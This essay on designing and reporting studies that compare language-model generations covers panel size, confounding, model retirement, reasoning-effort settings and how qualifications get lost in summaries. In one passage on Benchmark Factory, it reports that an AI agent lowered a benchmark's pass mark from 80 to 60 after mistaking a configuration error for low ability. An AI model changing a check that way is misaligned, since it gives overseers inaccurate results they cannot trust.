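Suppose δ is 0.010 and σ is 0.012. Then n = 2 × 2.80² × 0.012² / 0.010² = 22.6, so the study needs about 23 models from each generation, or 46 in all. The assumed σ is realistic, since the highlight study implies a σ of about 0.011. Its 18 arms span 0.041, and 18 values from a bell curve typically span about 3.6 standard deviations.

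The number needed depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Difference to detect | Models needed in each generation |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 91 |
| 0.010 | 23 |
| 0.020 | 6 |

A balanced panel of 18 models, six from each year, could detect a difference of about 0.020. The rise in the highlight study was 0.024, so the panel would probably detect it if balancing did not reduce it. If model size and open or closed weights accounted for half of the rise, the chance of detecting the other half would be only about 40%. Testing whether open and closed models improve at different rates would require more models, about 180 to detect a difference of 0.010 between their rises from one generation to the next.

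Successor pairs need fewer models because whatever a vendor's two models share cancels out when their scores are compared. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, the same formula gives 12 pairs, or 24 models, instead of 46. Nobody has measured that correlation for reader highlights, so the number needed could be higher or lower.

### Why more documents or more pairs don't help much

Adding documents makes each model's score more precise but doesn't reduce the true spread between models. In the highlight study, the standard error of one model's score is about 0.005. If the σ of 0.012 includes this error, the true spread is √(0.012² − 0.005²), or about 0.011. Doubling the number of documents would lower the requirement from 23 models per generation to 21, and unlimited documents would lower it only to 19. The real reduction is probably smaller, because every model reads the same documents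 and some of the error cancels. More documents also help show that a result holds for other texts.

Counting pairs of models is more misleading, because 23 models make 253 pairs that are not independent of each other. Suppose each model has its own tendency to agree with others, and a pair's score is the sum of the two tendencies. The variance of the average over all pairs is then 4s²/n, where n is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the tendencies. Treating the pairs as independent gives 4s²/(n(n − 1)) instead, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(n − 1), or 2 for five models and 4.7 for 23.

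Even the number of models can overstate how much evidence there is. We can probably learn less about the models of 2026 from three variants of GPT-5.6 than from three models from different vendors.

### Old models are disappearing

Finding 23 models from 2024 is getting harder, especially closed ones. As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every Claude model from 2024 as retired on the company's own platforms, though its partners set their own dates for theirs. Google scheduled the September 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash to be retired a year after their release. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini and the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

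Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it, whereas researchers can lose access to a closed model when its developer retires it. The older models in a new panel will therefore tend to be open and the newer ones more mixed, which recreates the confounding that a balanced panel is meant to remove. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

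Nakayashiki and Watanabe left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their pooled results because it was "no longer served". But Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date, and in September Google announced that the 2.5 models would stay available to people who had actively used them before. The model may have been closed to the researchers' account but still open to others, in which case another team could collect the missing results.

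Nakayashiki and Watanabe wanted to include OLMo-3 because its training data are public, but no service offered it. A researcher with suitable hardware could download the weights and run it. Every model in the panel has undisclosed training data, so the study can't test whether models trained on different text would still agree.

### The name of a model does not guarantee which model answers

Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A researcher who reran an old script to compare 3.5 Flash with 3.6 Flash would be comparing 3.6 Flash with itself and find no progress. Google announced the change, so a careful researcher could avoid this mistake.

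Providers make other changes without announcing them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models at 10 companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so they flagged only large, abrupt shifts.

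Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models and none were in the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. Most of the monitored models were open, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Going by the figures for each company, models at the seven companies that mainly host open weights changed about 1.1 times a year, compared with 0.3 times at OpenAI, xAI and Azure. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and none of the companies contacted gave details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

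This matters for the highlight study because it reached its open models through a proxy and its closed models directly. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested the proxy's effect by running GPT-4o both ways. Its answers through the two routes agreed at +0.106, about the same as two direct calls (+0.101), and the paired contrast between the routes was −0.003 (95% interval −0.021 to +0.015). This suggests the proxy itself has little effect. But GPT-4o is closed, so few companies can host it, whereas many run their own copies of open models. The check doesn't show whether those copies behave alike.

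*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gives some evidence that the host serving a model affects how closely it agrees with humans. Grayzel compared models' pass-or-fail verdicts on 200 proofs with those of human graders, and ran three open models four times each. Agreement varied least between runs for Gemma-4-31B (standard deviation 0.011), which ran on one host for about 93% of its answers, and most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.024), which ran on ten. With only three models, this pattern could easily be chance. Running the downloaded weights on one machine would rule out differences between hosts.

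### Failed outputs

A low score can also mean that a model didn't do the task. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, left 22% of its documents in their original order. A model that scored zero on 22% of documents and 0.020 on the rest would average about 0.016.

Removing these failures would raise such a model's score by 28%. Even if every 2024 model had failed this often, that would account for only a small part of the near-tripling in agreement with readers. Less obvious failures, such as a ranking that is careful at first and then follows document order, could account for more of the increase.

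Whether to count failures depends on the question. A publisher should count them, because its software would fail too. A researcher who wants to know whether newer models prefer different sentences should compare models on the documents they all completed. The choice can change the result. In *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 passed 5.3 percentage points more coding tasks than GPT-5.4 when missing answers counted as failures, and 3.9 points more on the tasks that both models answered.

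Sometimes the researchers' own software causes the failure. Phi-4 at first failed all 120 documents in the highlight study because the program requested more output than the model could handle. In *Benchmark Factory*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because its model name was invalid. The AI agent building the benchmark mistook this for low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60, and the team later retracted its acceptance of that benchmark. Complete failures like these are fairly easy to spot, but a fault that cuts off only the longest answers could be mistaken for a real difference between generations.

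### Some models vary more from run to run

GPT-4o's first and second answers agreed at +0.101, and GPT-5.4's at +0.272, which is 2.7 times as high. We can estimate how much this difference alone could contribute to the rise by assuming that both models have the same underlying preferences and that GPT-4o's answers just reflect them less consistently.

A model's randomness affects both sets of answers when two of its runs are compared, but only one set when the model is compared with a reader. Steadier answers would therefore multiply agreement between models by 2.7, but agreement with readers by only √2.7, or about 1.6. The reported factors are 3.2 and 2.9, respectively. If these two models were typical of their years, which is a big assumption, steadier answers could explain most of the rise in agreement between models, but only about a third of the rise in agreement with readers.

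Researchers used to reduce this noise by turning down the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and Google deprecated it in July. Researchers can still run each model several times and average the rankings. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but the averaged ranking no longer measures what a user gets from a single request.

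### Reasoning effort

Many newer models let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning, and this choice can affect scores as much as a new version does. In *Benchmark Factory*, raising Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass rate on coding tasks from 54.4% to 60.6%, a slightly larger gain than the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

Reasoning effort can have an even larger effect on agreement with people, but this depends on the model. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B matched human graders on 72% of proofs at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 84% at both its default and high settings, although it used about four times as many reasoning tokens at the high setting. A researcher who ran an older model at low effort and a newer one at high effort could therefore report a large gain even if generation had no effect.

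Giving every model the same effort setting doesn't fully solve this, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in two models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting barely changed how much two models wrote on arithmetic problems, and suggests that it acts more as an upper limit than a dial. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) calls on vendors to specify what each level controls. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) defines what a buyer gets by more than the model's name, including the model served, the effort setting, the prompt and the date of the run.

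The date matters because defaults change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic told users about the change, and it did not affect researchers who used the models through the API. But anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and again in March, without setting the effort themselves, would have compared two effort levels under the same model name.

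## Reporting a trend whose cause is unknown

Most researchers can't run the comparisons that would separate the causes, because vendors have retired the older models or keep the necessary details secret. Researchers can still report that newer models scored higher, but it is hard to word the result so that readers learn which scores rose without assuming an untested cause.

### Two meanings of "suggestive"

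Nakayashiki and Watanabe call their generation trend "suggestive", a word that also has a fairly precise statistical meaning. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed that a claim of a new discovery should need a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant, and that a result between 0.005 and 0.05 should be called "suggestive".

Their reason is that a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than most people think. They compare p-values with the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. Under reasonable assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to one of 14 to 26. If the odds were 10 to 1 against the effect before the study, they are still about 3 to 1 against it after a result at 0.05. Attempts to repeat published experiments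 are consistent with this. In psychology, 50% of findings with p-values below 0.005 were replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

In this statistical sense, "suggestive" means that the difference may be a fluke, and that more data of the same kind would show whether it is. Nakayashiki and Watanabe instead use the word because their panel can't separate the effect of generation from those of size and weight regime. A difference can be beyond doubt and still have an unknown cause. Takemoto found a correlation between model size and closeness to human moral preferences with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹³, yet concedes that isolating the effect of scale would take "controlled experiments that are impractical". Benjamin and colleagues agree that a stricter significance threshold doesn't address confounding.

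The highlight trend is probably suggestive in the statistical sense too. Nakayashiki and Watanabe give no p-value for the rise in agreement with readers. But if scores within a year have a standard deviation of 0.012, the figure used above to plan a panel, a difference of 0.024 between the mean scores of a group of five models and a group of six has a p-value of about 0.01.

If someone repeated the study with ten times as many models in the same proportions and found the same averages, the p-value would fall below one in a trillion. It would be just as small if closed models had always scored higher and neither kind had improved. The larger panel would include ten closed models from 2024 and ten open ones from 2026, so researchers could compare models of the same kind across years, but that would require a separate test. The panel would still contain no frontier model from 2024.

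### What three papers claim and what their designs support

In all three of these papers, the most prominent wording is stronger than a qualification that appears later:

| Paper | Wording in the abstract | Qualification elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | Agreement between models rises "most strongly with recency" | The trend is "suggestive and unseparated" |
| Takemoto | "systematic emergence of more reliable moral judgment with computational scale" | Nobody can practically isolate the effect of scale |
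| Huang and colleagues | Warm restraint is "moved by model generation, not by raw scale" | Some changes between versions come "without causal attribution" |

The abstract's phrase "most strongly with recency" ranks release year above size, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe write that the correlations behind this ranking "cannot be read as separating" the two. The abstract omits this caveat. The "Not With Readers" in the title is also stronger than the results, because the 2026 models agree with readers about as much as two readers agree with each other. To their credit, Nakayashiki and Watanabe repeat in the conclusion that generation is confounded with size and weight regime.

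Takemoto uses "more reliable" to mean that the scores of large models lie closer together than those of small ones. Takemoto judges this by eye from a plot and reports no test of it. The word "emergence" is the bigger problem because it implies that scale produces the improvement.

A company choosing between two existing models can ignore this problem, but a developer deciding whether to train a larger one needs to know whether size itself helps. Takemoto advises both and says that substantial improvement would require models at least ten times as large or another approach, such as extended reasoning. The study's design supports the advice on choosing a model much better than the advice on training a larger one.

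Huang and colleagues are the least consistent of the three. Their phrase "moved by" is causal, and they go on to equate generation with "the post-training recipe" and tell developers to fix the behaviour through alignment and data. But elsewhere they call their explanation of GPT-5's fall in advice restraint "a hypothesis under test, not a proven cause", and they acknowledge that outsiders can't run controlled training experiments on vendors' models. Their "not by raw scale" is also too strong, because size and quality have a rank correlation of 0.57 among their Qwen models.

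### Softer verbs don't solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to replace "moved by" with "associated with". Medical researchers have tried this for decades, and the results are not encouraging.

Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 articles from 18 leading journals, excluding randomised trials. For each article, three reviewers judged how strongly the sentence linking the supposed cause to the outcome implied causation. In the abstracts, they found no causal implication in 13.8% of cases, a weak one in 34.2%, a moderate one in 33.2% and a strong one in 18.7%. The most common linking word was "associate", and more than half of the reviewers thought "association" itself carried at least some causal meaning.

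In 44.5% of these articles, the recommendation implied more causation than the linking sentence did. An author can write "associated with" throughout and still tell doctors to change a treatment, which makes sense only if the treatment causes the outcome. A paper does the same when it reports a correlation with model size and then recommends training larger models.

Vague wording may make readers think better of a study. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants read abstracts of non-experimental research in either plainly causal or ambiguous statistical language. When the wording was ambiguous, they rated the study's design and analysis more highly and thought the study supported policy recommendations at least as well. The researchers recommend stating the causal question openly and explaining how far the study can answer it, rather than simply replacing "causes" with "predicts".

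For the highlight study, that would mean writing, "We can't tell from this panel whether newer models agree more with readers because they are newer, larger or differently trained."

### How qualifications disappear in retelling

A carefully worded result can lose its qualifications when others repeat it. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines with the research they cite. In 27.2% of the guideline statements, the strength of causation didn't match the original. The most common causal linking word was "associated" in the studies and "benefit" in the guidelines. The researchers caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake by the guideline's writers.

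Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries from ten models broadened the original conclusions. They looked for claims about whole categories instead of the people studied, past-tense findings restated in the present tense, and descriptions turned into advice. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

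The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

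Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse, so their study has a generation trend of its own. The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts contained a broad conclusion, for the same 100 medical abstracts and the simplest prompt:

| Line | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Llama 2: 31 (API) | Llama 3.3: 69 (API) |
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo: 30 (API) | GPT-4o: 45 (website); GPT-4.5: 21 (website) |
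| Claude | Claude 2: −1 (API) | 3.5 Sonnet: 11 (website); 3.7 Sonnet: 20 (website) |
| DeepSeek | none | 26 (website) |

Only the Llama models can be compared at the same size and with the same means of access. Their figure more than doubled, which is decent evidence about Llama. In the other rows, the newer models ran on the vendor's website, which may add its own instructions, although a regression found no significant difference between the websites and the usual API setting. GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, so the suggestion to try older models would be poor advice for some users. The suggested cause, training that rewards confident and helpful answers, is plausible but untested.

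These models date from 2023 to early 2025. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, most of them newer, on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, an average of 30% to 49% of rewrites changed how certain the claim sounded. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The errors could also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

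The judge in this study was another language model, GPT-5.4 mini. People agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, though the judge matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator did. The results also suggest that a model that does well on one task may not do well on another. The Claude models in the 2025 study didn't broaden conclusions significantly more than the original abstracts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 75% of scientific findings when asked to rewrite them as news.

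Researchers' own drafts may be losing qualifications in the same way. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" held steady. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but it is another before-and-after comparison, and more than one thing changed between the two periods.

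### The danger of saying too little

If qualifications disappear so easily, authors may want to add more of them. But *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) warns that researchers reacting to hype can wrongly play down what language systems can do.

Bowman's clearest example is a 2017 paper showing that misleading sentences could fool the best reading-comprehension systems of the time. On one version of the test, the best of those systems scored 39 out of 100, and a model from 2019 scored 69. Researchers were still citing the 2017 result years later as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained language models, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

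Bowman argues that this damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe a researcher who says it doesn't work, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warnings about bias. Underestimating current systems also leaves society less prepared for better ones.

Bowman is arguing against false or outdated claims about what models can't do, and says that this is compatible with resisting hype. Still, the worry applies to the highlight study. A reader who takes "suggestive" in the statistical sense may conclude that the rise itself is doubtful, and someone may then cite the study as showing no real change.

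How confident the authors can be depends on the claim:

- **The models tested.** The rise of 0.024 is real for these 11 models on documents like these. Each model's score has a standard error of about 0.005, so the difference between the two averages probably has one of 0.003 to 0.007.
- **Other models from 2024 and 2026.** They probably differ in the same direction, but a p-value of about 0.01 from a panel that nobody drew at random is only moderate evidence.
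- **The cause.** The panel gives almost no guidance on whether release year, size or training made the difference.

Hedging all three claims equally would understate the first and overstate the last. The paper can state the rise firmly and say that its cause is unknown.

### A working procedure

1. **State the question.** Say whether the trend concerns the models on offer, models of equal size and training, or the cause of a change. The highlight panel bears mainly on the models on offer, and even there its authors didn't choose models to represent what people use.

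2. **Print the panel's make-up beside the trend.** A small table of models by year, size tier and weight regime is enough. Nakayashiki and Watanabe describe the mix for 2024 and 2026 next to their results, which is better than most papers, but readers have to work out 2025 for themselves.

3. **Give an interval and the number of models.** "153 pairs" sounds like far more evidence than "18 models". If the interval comes from resampling documents, say so.

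4. **Show the results within strata, including the empty ones.** Writing "no frontier models from 2024" tells readers that the comparison was impossible. If the row is missing, they may assume that someone made the comparison and found nothing.

5. **Mark which choices came before the results.** Nakayashiki and Watanabe looked for surface features, such as definitional verbs, that distinguish the sentences only models chose from those only readers chose. With eight models picked after seeing which ones agreed most, no feature stood out. With all 18, two of the 11 features did, though neither survived a correction for the number of tests. The authors kept the full panel because their advance plan called for it. Outsiders should be able to check such a plan, which they can't do for the hypotheses that Huang and colleagues registered internally.

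6. **Report failed predictions.** Nakayashiki and Watanabe did this for the later OpenAI models and also for an earlier check. They had written that something must be wrong if any two models agreed more than a model agrees with itself, and one pair out of 153 did (0.289, compared with 0.272 for GPT-5.4). They published this and explained why they went on, which lets readers judge the explanation.

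7. **Say what result would change the conclusion.** "A balanced panel would settle it" names a study but no result. A more useful version would be: "If 2026 models score less than 0.010 above 2024 models of the same size tier and weight regime, we will conclude that most of the rise came from the make-up of our panel." The new panel would need to be large enough to estimate a difference of that size.

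8. **Put the qualification in the title, abstract and captions.** People often copy a chart without the text around it. A caption for this one could read: "Agreement with readers by release year. 2024: five models, four open, none frontier. 2026: six models, one open, three frontier. The effects of year, size and access are not separated."

### Rewriting one sentence

Take an invented headline: "AI is learning what readers care about, with agreement nearly tripling in two years."

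"Learning" implies a cause, and "nearly tripling" makes a small difference sound large. A version without either would be "Newer language models agree with readers more than older ones do."

This is better, but it's still a present-tense claim about all language models, the kind of broad conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee found in many summaries. Specifying the models and using the past tense fixes that: "In a test of 18 language models, the six from 2026 agreed with readers more than the five from 2024 did."

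The last step adds the size of the difference and why its cause is unknown: "In a test of 18 language models, the six from 2026 agreed with readers more than the five from 2024, by about a third of a sentence per article after allowing for position and length. The newer models were also more often closed and more often frontier models, so the test can't show whether release date, size or training made the difference."

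The final version contains no "may" or "suggests" that a summariser could remove. If someone quotes only its first sentence, readers will miss the warning about the cause, but what they read will still be true.
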